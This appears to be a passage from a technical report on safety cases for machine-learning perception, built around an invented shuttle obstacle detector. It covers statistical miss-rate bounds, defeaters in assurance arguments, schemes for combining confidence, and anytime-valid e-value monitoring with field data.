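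Those five justifications depend on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, and the study gives no bound on how often they do. The monitor passes a result if both networks name the same sign and their boxes overlap by at least 32%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. Two equal boxes offset by half their width would pass. The researchers chose 32% so that the networks would agree often enough to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, but safety depends on how often they agree on a wrong answer.

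Joint errors are quite possible, since both data sets had to cover the same three airports and four kinds of weather. A sign design not found at those airports could confuse both networks. A statistical bound could limit how often joint errors are expected, but it would need more data. Of the 552 images listed in the study, 48 show snow. Even if neither network made a mistake on those 48 images, and each image counted as an independent unit, the upper bound on the joint error rate in snow would be 6% at 95% confidence.

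### Railway signals

European railways already require safety cases for signalling under the standard EN 50129. A bound would go into the case's technical safety report, and the conditions under which the bound holds would go into the list of application conditions that the operator must meet.

In 2023 Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied conformal prediction and conformal risk control to detecting railway signals. Zouzou and colleagues took their measure of how much the boxes grow from that line of work. For a train, the method could support a claim that the predicted region contains the whole signal, at a chosen miss rate. The safety case would still have to show that the system recognises a red light as red and identifies which track the signal applies to.

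It is also hard to decide what counts as an independent unit in signal data. A train that passes a signal every day for a year supplies hundreds of images of that one signal. If the system will run only on that line, separate journeys may be the right units, because future journeys will pass the same signals in new weather and light. If the operator wants to extend the system to other lines, the engineers need data from many lines, and one line counts as little more than one unit.

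### What authorities have accepted

None of the three aviation papers reports that an authority has accepted its evidence, and Zouzou and colleagues mention no such acceptance for the railway work. Dmitriev and colleagues carried out their compliance analysis themselves, and Feldman and colleagues call their monitor a proof of concept.

The FAA has accepted other evidence about a neural network, used in a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues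 expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025, but EASA's summary from September 2026 names no approved system.

The cruising-altitude function would also be a good candidate for a first statistical bound. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing power, so engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input. They could draw thousands of independent flights from airline records and label them without human error. A camera detector lacks both advantages, so an applicant who starts with one has to defend the labels and the sampling as well as an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

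## Finding and answering reasons to doubt a statistical claim

An assessor deciding whether to approve the shuttle will look for specific reasons to doubt the engineers' argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. Engineers can build the safety case around defeaters using either of two methods. In eliminative argumentation, they list their reasons for doubt and become more confident as they remove them. In Assurance 2.0, they must answer every doubt, or record it and explain why they can accept it.

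### Three kinds of defeater

A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken distinguishes these as rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeat, respectively. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates the three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the claim is false, and the doubt is a rebutting defeater. If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is false, and the doubt is an undermining defeater. If Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies, the doubt is an undercutting defeater, because the evidence is true but doesn't settle whether Tweety can fly yet.

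Suppose the shuttle engineers have now recorded the 427 drives their expanded argument needs. (All the shuttle's numbers are invented.) They tested detector 3.2 on one random encounter from each drive, using a threshold from the 50 older drives, and found no misses. They offer this as evidence that the miss rate, going by the labels, is at most 0.7% with 95% confidence.

One missed pedestrian cannot refute a claim about a miss rate in the way that one penguin refutes the claim that all birds fly. The engineers would need to see at least six misses in 300 further drives to reject the 0.7% claim at the 5% level. Most doubts about a statistical claim are therefore undermining or undercutting, which means that the miss rate may still be low, but the engineers no longer have good reason to believe it is.

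### Removing doubts one at a time

Goodenough and colleagues first called their method eliminative induction, and the name later changed to eliminative argumentation. Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They ask what could make this evidence worthless or insufficient, and end up with six defeaters:

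- The reviewers looked at an old design.
- The review process was deficient.
- The logs are inaccurate.
- There were too few user trials.
- The users were not typical.
- The conditions of use were not typical.

In the example, the first four doubts have been dealt with, leaving the last two. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6 and read it as "four out of six". It is neither a fraction nor a probability. They care mainly about the two remaining doubts, because engineers can decide whether those deserve more work.

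Under this method, a successful test counts only once somebody says which doubt it removes. The shuttle's 427 drives remove the doubt that the detector might miss more than 0.7% of encounters like those tested, but not doubts about the labels. But counting the doubts removed ignores how strong the evidence is and how serious each doubt was. Four thousand drives without a miss would count the same as 427, because either would remove one doubt.

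### Answering every doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a stricter standard for Assurance 2.0. Confidence in the top claim should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. They assess this confidence by asking whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives challenge, and what risks remain.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which a reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument. Until someone resolves the doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top, count as "unsupported". Investigators may refute the doubt with a separate argument. If they confirm it, the engineers must either change the argument, and possibly the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and justify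 in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. Refuted doubts can stay on file for later reviewers who have the same worry.

The method also separates what the evidence is from what it means. "No misses on 427 drives" is a measurement, and "the miss rate is at most 0.7%" is a conclusion that engineers draw from it. To judge that step, they can ask how much more probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true than if it is false. One measure of this is

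log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose, for example, that none of the shuttle's original 999 encounters on 50 drives had been a miss. If the encounters were independent, a detector with a 2% miss rate would have about a two in a billion chance of producing that result, so the evidence would almost rule it out. But if all the misses come from condensation on 2% of drives, as in the earlier example, the chance is 36%. This one undercutting defeater makes almost conclusive evidence weak, because even a perfect detector, which would produce the result every time, is then only 2.7 times as likely to do so.

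### Seven doubts about the shuttle's evidence

A reviewer of the shuttle's evidence node could raise at least these doubts:

| Doubt | Kind | Check that could settle it | What is left otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drives depend on one another | Undercutting | Dates, routes and vehicles of all drives | A weaker bound that counts days |
| The data lack a condition | Undercutting | Recording dates and weather compared with the timetable | A narrower claim, or an allowance for the condition |
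| Wrong labels hide misses | Undermining | A second team labels all 427 encounters | Mistakes that both teams make |
| The engineers chose the threshold after seeing the test data | Undercutting | A dated copy of the threshold, held by an outsider | A weaker bound that counts the settings they tried |
| They left out a failed attempt | Undercutting | The test log compared with the vehicle's mileage | A weaker bound that counts possible attempts |
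| The shuttle has a new camera | Undermining | Part numbers, then new drives if the camera differs | A claim about the old camera only |
| An attacker chooses what the camera sees | Undercutting | None | A claim that excludes attacks, and a separate security argument |

**Dependent encounters.** Taking one encounter per drive doesn't make the drives independent. Suppose the log shows seven drives a day on 61 days. If whether the detector works depends largely on the day's weather, the engineers have 61 independent units, one per day, and 61 units without a miss support a bound no tighter than 4.8%.

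**A missing condition.** Suppose the 61 days all fell between April and September, so the data contain no low winter sun. The engineers can wait for winter or limit the claim to summer. They could also assume the detector always fails in low sun. If low sun accounts for 0.5% of the year's encounters, this assumption raises the bound from 0.7% to about 1.2%, which is above the target.

**Label errors.** There are only 427 test encounters, so a second team can relabel all of them instead of a sample. If it finds one hidden miss, the bound rises to about 1.1%. After relabeling, the 0.2% that the engineers' argument allows for wrong labels only has to cover errors that both teams make, such as overlooking a child behind a hedge.

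Choosing a threshold late may turn out to be harmless. Wider regions never miss more obstacles, so if the engineers adjusted only the width, the bound holds for any width that produced no misses on the test drives. If they also chose among ten detection thresholds, the Bonferroni correction raises the bound to about 1.2%.

**An unreported failure.** A detector with a true miss rate of just over 0.7% has about a 5% chance of completing 427 drives without a miss, and a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A failed attempt may leave no record, but the recording vehicle's mileage limits how many there could have been. If the mileage allows at most five attempts, the same correction gives a bound on the miss rate of about 1.1%.

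Goodenough and colleagues classify a review of an outdated keypad design as an undermining problem. Test results from an old camera have much the same problem once the engineers switch to a new one. The engineers need 427 new drives because the old recordings cannot replace recordings from the new camera.

The bound describes random encounters, so it does not cover an attacker who picks a coat to fool the detector. Testers can search for such coats, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. A coat that fools the detector would rebut the 0.7% bound only if people wore it often. The engineers therefore have to exclude attacks from the claim and argue about them separately.

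*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers decide which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each is to prove right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. The shuttle's reviewer should probably start with the mileage and part numbers, which take an afternoon to check and could invalidate the whole test, before turning to the winter drives, which take months.

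### Conformal prediction as a guard on a sensor

In Adelard's 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues consider conformal prediction as a possible "guard" rather than as a way to bound a miss rate. A guard is a check that runs alongside a machine-learning sensor and triggers a recovery action, such as slowing down, when it finds a problem. A safety case needs more confidence in the guard than in the sensor, so the templates avoid machine learning in guards where possible.

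A guard has to evaluate each prediction, but a conformal guarantee does not apply to predictions individually. According to the templates, the stated confidence, such as 99%, applies to the algorithm, and confidence in any specific prediction may be higher or lower. The method can even output an empty set or a set of all possible answers.

Engineers can still get a single answer with two scores attached. Suppose the shuttle also has a classifier that labels each obstacle. For every possible label, the method computes a p-value, which is the share of cases, counting the new one, that fit their labels no better than the new input fits that label. The classifier reports the label with the highest p-value. That highest p-value is the answer's credibility, and one minus the second-highest is its confidence. With 999 calibration cases, the invented results for a pedestrian and for a horse, which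 the classifier has never seen, might be:

| | Pedestrian in view | Horse in view |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for "pedestrian" | 0.600 | 0.004 |
| p-value for "cyclist" | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| p-value for "vehicle" | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Reported label | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Confidence | 97% | 99.8% |
| Credibility | 60% | 0.4% |

The classifier mislabels the horse and assigns higher confidence to that label than to the correct one. Confidence is high whenever the other labels fit badly, even if the chosen label fits badly too. The low credibility reveals the problem, so a guard would probably need a minimum for both confidence and credibility.

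A guard that rejects every answer with a credibility of 1% or less will reject at most 1% of ordinary inputs on average. Credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label, and under exchangeability that p-value is 1% or less at most 1% of the time. But the guard could accept any number of unfamiliar inputs, since a mannequin, for example, might fit the label "pedestrian" very well. The templates state only that a credibility threshold could be somewhat effective, and that more work is needed to turn the two scores into confidence in the sensor.

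They also describe how the guard can fail. If engineers add new inputs to the comparison data, several similar strange inputs can make one another look normal. An attacker could manipulate an input to get past the guard, or push the score out of range so that the vehicle keeps stopping. Bloomfield and colleagues expect evidence that the assumptions behind any such proof hold, just as the shuttle's bound depends on its sub-claims.

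The shuttle's current detector could not use this guard. It widens every region by the same distance, so the region it outputs for a horse doesn't show that the horse is unfamiliar. The engineers would need the separate classifier or another score that measures how unusual an input is.

### A condition nobody has thought of

Even if the engineers remove or accept all seven doubts, the detector may still fail under a condition nobody has thought of, and no check can remove this doubt.

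In eliminative argumentation, an unanswered doubt stays on the list as an unremoved defeater, and the engineers decide whether it matters enough to justify more work. In Assurance 2.0, it leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody accepts the doubt as a residual risk and justifies doing so. The engineers then have to say how much harm an unknown condition could do, which differs from claim to claim.

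The engineers have a good answer to this doubt for the miss rate, because they drew the drives at random from the timetable. The 0.7% bound therefore covers every condition that could have turned up on those drives, whether or not anyone listed it. It leaves out only conditions outside the sampled period, including any that have arisen since. The engineers can't give the same answer for the collision hazard, because a condition that affects one encounter in 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 427 encounters, yet could still push the collision rate far above the target. They would need other evidence that the emergency brake works in conditions they have not foreseen.

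An eliminative score would show one remaining doubt in both cases, so the requirement to justify a residual risk is more useful here. But Assurance 2.0's rules treat an accepted residual risk as if it were false, so the top claim can count as fully supported, just as if the engineers had refuted the doubt. A manager who sees only the top claim cannot tell whether the doubt was refuted or accepted, so the engineers should state the accepted risks next to that claim.

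An unknown condition also seems to contradict the goal of indefeasible confidence, because discovering one would be new information that could change the judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues concede in their report on defeaters that the judgement may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

### Doubts that nobody listed

A common objection to eliminative argumentation is that removing the listed doubts gives no information about unlisted ones. A careless team can list three easy doubts, remove them all and report 3|3, while a thorough team that removes nine of twelve reports 9|12. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, makes the problem worse by describing an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, a condition no team could verify.

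Goodenough and colleagues are more careful in their 2013 paper. They accept that people can always think of more doubts, and that this disturbs newcomers to the method. They reply that new information can overturn any safety case, and that engineers always have to decide when they have resolved enough doubts. Their method makes that decision explicit so that others can review it. This is a fair defence of keeping the list of doubts, but it gives no reason to treat the score as a measure of safety.

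Engineers can also include the possibility that the list is incomplete as a reason for doubt. The keypad argument includes the undercutting defeater that the team may not have identified every relevant design error. Assurance 2.0 requires a side claim that the cases considered are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that parts which work now may soon fail, so the electrician has to extend the argument to cover how long the light will last. The objection helps because it is specific, whereas the electrician could not have refuted an objection that something might be missing.

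The most practical response is therefore to search better for defeaters. According to BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the company asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that their tendency to look for confirmation helps them find faults. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in challengers from outside the developer, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Adelard held workshops with outside experts to collect defeaters for its templates.

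Random sampling helps with unknown road conditions because it gives unlisted weather a chance to appear in the data. It does not help in the same way with these doubts, since it cannot reveal an unlisted fault in the labelling software.

Two separate review teams can roughly estimate how many doubts they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 doubts and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, for 14 in all. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's doubts. If it found the same share of all doubts, the total is 15, and one is still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same difficult doubts.

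## Estimating confidence in the whole argument

An assessor who has gone through every listed doubt about the shuttle still has to decide how strongly to believe the engineers' claim. Their 427 drives without a miss support a miss rate of at most 0.7% "with 95% confidence". (All numbers in the shuttle example are invented, including the degrees of belief.) The 95% describes the method that produced the bound, so the assessor's belief should also depend on what she knew before the test and on whether the method's assumptions hold.

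### Why 95% confidence is not 95% belief

If the engineers repeated the whole test many times with new drives, their method would give a true bound at least 95% of the time. The bound from the one test they ran is either true or false.

Suppose detectors of this type are either good, missing 0.1% of obstacles, or bad, missing 0.8%. A good detector has a 65% chance of completing 427 drives without a miss, and a bad one has a 3.2% chance. If the assessor thought the two kinds equally likely before the test, then after a test with no misses she should be 65/(65 + 3.2), or about 95%, confident that the detector is good and the 0.7% claim is true. If she knew beforehand that nine out of ten such detectors are bad, the same result should leave her only about 69% confident.

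Reading the 95% as a degree of belief means assuming that every miss rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that such a starting point can be dangerously optimistic when testers see few or no failures, because it adds unjustified assumptions.

The calculation also depends on the test being valid. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that handles 4,602 demands without failing. This supports a failure probability below one in a thousand with 99% confidence, provided that the tests match real use and the testers notice every failure. An assessor who is unsure of either condition has to be less confident. If the shuttle's assessor is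 90% confident that the assumptions hold, and would be 95% confident in the bound if they did, she can justify only 85.5% confidence in the bound unless she has some other reason to accept it.

### What a little doubt costs

In the early 1990s, British experts assessed the software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor. They could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show that the software met its requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. Bishop and colleagues report that some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger figure could treat the weaker one as certain, and they worked out when this is justified.

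Suppose the assessor believes with probability 1 − d that the failure probability is at most p, and will say nothing more. For her, the chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how strongly she believes in each. This average is highest if all her belief in values up to p sits exactly at p, and all her doubt sits at 1, meaning a system that always fails. So

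P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − d)p + d.

For the shuttle, 5% doubt raises a 1% bound on the miss rate to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and 10% doubt raises it to about 11%. An assessor who wants to claim one in 1,000 from a bound of one in 10,000, as in the Sizewell reasoning, must have less than about 0.09% doubt.

The result is at least d, however small p is. The shuttle's hazard target allows five collisions in ten million encounters. An assessor who used only this formula would therefore need a doubt below five in ten million, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would justify so little doubt.

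This also limits what more testing can achieve. Suppose the 5% doubt is about the labels and how the drives were sampled. Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many drives and only reduces the worst case from about 6% to 5.1%. Halving the doubt instead, perhaps by having a second team label the data, reduces the worst case to about 3.5%. Past a certain point, the engineers should spend their money on checking the assumptions rather than on more drives.

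The assumption that a system always fails is extreme, and a single success rules it out. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who starts out 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.05%. They calculate that 50 demands without a failure reduce the worst-case probability from about 5% to 0.09%, although no number of successes can bring it below 0.05%. They again assume that the demands are representative and that every failure is detected, so successes on the shuttle's test drives cannot remove doubt about whether those drives are representative or correctly labelled.

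The assessor may be able to set a ceiling, m, on what the miss rate would be if the assumptions failed, which changes the formula to (1 − d)p + dm. If she can defend a ceiling of 15%, the detector's miss rate at dusk, then 5% doubt gives a worst case of only 1.7%. The evidence for the ceiling must not rely on the assumptions she doubts.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that engineers can use the conservative figure directly in the calculation for a larger system. This works when failure probabilities are added, but it can understate the risk when they are multiplied, as with backups. Suppose the detector has a bound of 1% and the emergency brake a bound of 0.01%, and both bounds rest on one assumption with 5% doubt. Multiplying the two conservative figures gives a 0.3% chance that both fail. But if the assumption is false, both might fail every time, so the worst case is 5%.

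Doubts of a few per cent are plausible. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

### Combining beliefs about three sub-claims

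The assessor also has to get d from somewhere. The shuttle's 1% claim needs three sub-claims: the miss rate by the labels is at most 0.7%, wrong labels hide misses in at most 0.2% of encounters, and undetected departures from the domain add at most 0.1%. Suppose she believes these with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%. Her belief that all three hold depends on the scheme she uses and on what else she is willing to assume:

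| Scheme | What she has to add | Belief that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Nothing | At least 55% |
| Product | Independence | 61% |
| Bayesian network | A cause that affects all three | 66% |
| Chain rule | Belief in each sub-claim if the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Dempster–Shafer belief functions | How much evidence there is against each | 61% to 84% |
| Subjective logic | How to count the undecided part | 72% |

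Doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% about three sub-claims add up to 45%, so the probability that all three are true is at least 55%. If the sub-claims are independent, multiplying their probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80% gives 61%. The chain rule allows for dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, start with the same three probabilities and suppose that the second sub-claim has a probability of 89% if the first is true, and the third 95% if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, or 76%.

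**A Bayesian network.** Suppose all three sub-claims depend on whether the recording team kept accurate logs, which the assessor believes with 90% probability. If it did, she gives the sub-claims 95%, 90% and 85%, and otherwise 45%, 40% and 35%. These figures average out to her original beliefs, and the chance that all three hold is

0.9 × (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) + 0.1 × (0.45 × 0.40 × 0.35) ≈ 66%.

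She can also use the network to trace how evidence against one sub-claim affects the rest of the argument. If a second labelling shows that the sub-claim about labels is false, she trusts the logs less, and her confidence in the 0.7% bound falls from 90% to 75%.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply a larger network to software that has passed its tests. With inputs that they say are made up, passing raises the belief that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%. Most of that belief was there before the test, and incorrect software would also pass 33% of the time. The 33% is partly due to an unreliable check on the test results, which plays the same role as the shuttle's labels. Testing only when the specification is easy to test reduces it to 13%.

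**Belief functions.** In Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor can leave part of her belief undecided. Suppose she divides her belief among "true", "false" and "undecided" as 90/2/8 for the first sub-claim, 85/5/10 for the second and 80/10/10 for the third. If the evidence for each sub-claim is independent, her belief that all three hold is the product of the "true" parts, 61%. The plausibility that all three hold is one minus her belief that at least one is false, which is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 84%. The gap between 61% and 84% comes from missing evidence, and she couldn't show it with a single probability.

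The theory also includes Dempster's rule for combining sources that address the same question, which can give strange results when the sources conflict. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that bad labels caused a failure, another is 99% sure that a software fault did, and both give the remaining 1% to the camera. The rule discards the combinations that contradict each other, which leaves the camera as the cause with 100% certainty.

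**Subjective logic**, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three parts and adds a base rate, the share of the undecided part that counts as belief. With a base rate of one half, the three sub-claims get 94%, 90% and 85%, and their product is 72%. The choice of base rate matters most when there is little evidence, which is also when it is hardest to defend.

These results differ mainly because of different assumptions about how the sub-claims depend on one another and how to treat missing evidence. An assessor who reports only "72%" hides those assumptions. All of the results are too low for the doubt formula to support a low miss rate. With the network's 66%, the formula gives a worst-case miss rate of about 35%.

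### When a second line of argument helps

The shuttle's three sub-claims must all be true, so each one adds doubt. Engineers can also offer two complete arguments for the same claim, called legs, so that the claim may still have support if one leg proves worthless. If the reasons for doubting the legs are independent, engineers can multiply the doubts in each leg to get the overall doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that testing software gives 95% belief in a claim and analysing its code gives 90%, which leaves a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

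For the shuttle, one leg could be the 427 test drives and the other a separate trial by another organisation. But the two legs may share assumptions. Suppose the doubts are again 5% and 10%, and that 3 percentage points of each come from a labelling manual that both teams use. If the manual is wrong, both legs fail, so the total doubt is

3% + 97% × (2/97) × (7/97) ≈ 3.1%,

about six times what independence would give. A third trial with the same manual could not reduce it below 3%. A different manual would help more than a larger trial.

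Dependence between the legs of an argument matters most when the legs are weak. For two legs with 49% belief each, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a combined belief of 74% if the legs are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Their treatment of doubt about independence seems wrong. They multiply the 99.5% from the two software legs by a 90% belief that the legs are independent, and get 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95%, so adding evidence has lowered confidence in the claim. If the legs are dependent, the stronger one still supports the claim. A better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

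According to Bishop and colleagues, a British defence standard recommended two diverse legs in 1996 but gave no guidance on how much confidence this adds. They also suggest that an expert might plausibly see some chance that very simple software has no faults at all, if its correctness has been formally checked. Such an argument could be part of a second leg for the shuttle's emergency brake controller, but not for the detector, because its engineers already know that it misses some obstacles.

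### Graydon and Holloway's objection

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve published schemes. Where they could, they reproduced a scheme's own example, changed the inputs and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine of the schemes, they found a case where the results did not make sense. The other three had no worked example they could test this way.

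In a Dempster–Shafer scheme, an argument covering 21 hazards produced a belief of 0.80 that engineers had dealt with them all. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly contradicted the claim, and the belief fell only to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the belief fell to 0.08. In a scheme based on Bayesian networks, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell from 89% to 86%.

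Graydon and Holloway object that the schemes need weights and judgements for which nobody has a reliable source, and that few of the papers specify what result would be good enough to approve a system. They do not blame probability theory. They also found very little testing. One scheme was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers used the students' answers both to set the scheme's parameters and to check it. In a survey about another scheme, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. They conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on any of the schemes to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

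Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and dealing with its defeaters. They would reject a sub-claim with strong evidence against it before any arithmetic could hide the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence by the belief that the list of hazards is complete, which is a much more sensible way to handle an untrustworthy list. In the Bayesian-network example, this gives 76.5% when that belief is 85%, and would give 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

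The reply works for the extreme cases but not for the ones in between. When an argument divides the risks among separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average of the beliefs. Suppose an argument covers 20 equally weighted hazards, and an assessor has 95% belief that the engineers have controlled each of the first 19 and 70% belief that they have controlled the last. The assessor might well accept all 20 sub-claims as true. The average is then about 94%, but the belief that the engineers have controlled every hazard cannot exceed 70%. The average instead estimates how likely the system is to cope with a single hazard picked at random according to the weights.

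Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the average partly because products and sums of doubts always give a low figure for a large argument. But a low figure may be correct when a claim needs every sub-claim to be true. If twenty independent sub-claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%.

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for a scheme that estimates confidence. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's recalculated examples do not show whether a scheme passes any of these tests. The doubt formula is safer because it is a proven worst case, but someone still has to estimate d by judgement.

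### Judging confidence without a score

The usual alternative is structured review, with checklists, listed defeaters and reviewers from outside the project. Britain's nuclear safety principles, as quoted by Bishop and colleagues, require independent "confidence-building". A team with no ties to the suppliers checks the finished software, and an independent reviewer assesses the test programme. If these reviewers find weaknesses in how the software was produced, the developers must add measures to address them.

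Assurance 2.0 also sorts the remaining doubts by risk. A doubt that poses too much risk by itself is "significant", and the engineers have to resolve it. Smaller doubts are "minor", but reviewers must watch how many there are. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

Describing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that managers relied on calculated risks before the Challenger disaster although the engineers had serious concerns about the O-rings. A review should therefore record the specific reason for each doubt, whether or not it gives the doubt a number.

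The assessor can still use the doubt formula to work out how much doubt the design can tolerate. With a 1% bound and 5% doubt, the rest of the shuttle must be designed for a detector that may miss 6% of obstacles, so the design can allow at most about one miss in 120,000 to end in a collision, instead of one in 20,000. The emergency brake would have to provide the extra protection, much as the hardware backup did at Sizewell B, and the evidence for the brake must not depend on the same labels and drives as the evidence for the detector.

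## Updating the claim with field data

So far, the claim about the shuttle rests on drives that the engineers recorded before it carried passengers. In service, every drive adds evidence for or against the 1% miss rate, and the operator will check the totals every week. (All the shuttle's numbers are still invented.) The earlier tests don't allow for these weekly checks, because the engineers have to choose the number of encounters in advance.

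### Why repeated checks weaken a fixed-sample bound

At 95% confidence, the binomial bound supports a miss rate limit of 1% after 299 encounters with no misses, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. If the engineers check at each of these points and stop as soon as the detector passes, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the first check. The later checks add 2.6, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points, which brings the total chance of wrongly accepting the detector to about 12%. That chance would approach 100% if they kept adding checks.

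Engineers who know how many checks they will make can divide the 5% among those checks. For monitoring with no planned end, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values instead.

### A bet that stays valid at every check

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair under that hypothesis, so large winnings are evidence against it. An e-process is updated as data arrive, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.

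The shuttle engineers want to reject the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 1%. They start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the rate is 0.1%. After each encounter, they multiply their money by the probability of the outcome at 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%:

- no miss: 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
- a miss: 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the true miss rate is p, the expected multiplier is 0.1p + 1.00909(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is 1% and falls as p rises, so the money cannot grow on average under the hypothesis.

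Now suppose the engineers stop when their money reaches 20, or after T encounters if it never does. Their expected money when they stop is still at most 1. It is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever they reach their goal, so

20 × P(the money reaches 20 within T encounters) ≤ 1.

The probability is therefore at most 5%. This is true for every T, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%, however often the engineers look. For a general error probability δ the threshold is 1/δ, and the result is called Ville's inequality.

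Without a miss, the engineers need (0.999/0.99)ⁿ ≥ 20, which takes 332 encounters. One miss loses them nine-tenths of their money and raises the total number of successes they need to 586. If there are no misses, being able to check after every encounter requires 33 more encounters than the fixed-sample test, which needs 299.

The best bet depends on the true miss rate. At 0.5% the shuttle's claim is true, but this bet would lose money in the long run, because it gains only when the rate is below about 0.39%. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives a more cautious form, which for the shuttle would multiply the money by 1.005 after a success and by 0.505 after a miss. It starts slowly but recovers better from misses:

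| Misses so far | Successes needed, number fixed in advance | Successes needed, bet on 0.1% | Successes needed, cautious bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 601 |
| 1 | 472 | 586 | 738 |
| 2 | 626 | 840 | 875 |
| 3 | 770 | 1,095 | 1,012 |

The engineers have to choose a bet before they see the data. They can also split their stake equally between two bets, since the average of several e-values is itself an e-value.

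They can get a bound instead of a yes-or-no answer by running a separate bet against every possible miss rate and ruling out each rate whose bet reaches 20. The rates that remain after each encounter form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With 95% confidence, every interval in the sequence contains the true miss rate. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the bet on 0.1% gives an upper limit of 0.40%, compared with 0.30% for the fixed-sample bound.

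None of this corrects for dependence in the data. In the earlier condensation example, the true miss rate is 2%, but there is a 71% chance that condensation affects none of the first 17 drives, in which case the money reaches 20 during the 17th. The engineers still have to take one encounter from each drive.

### Mileage arguments

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound for a whole vehicle is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

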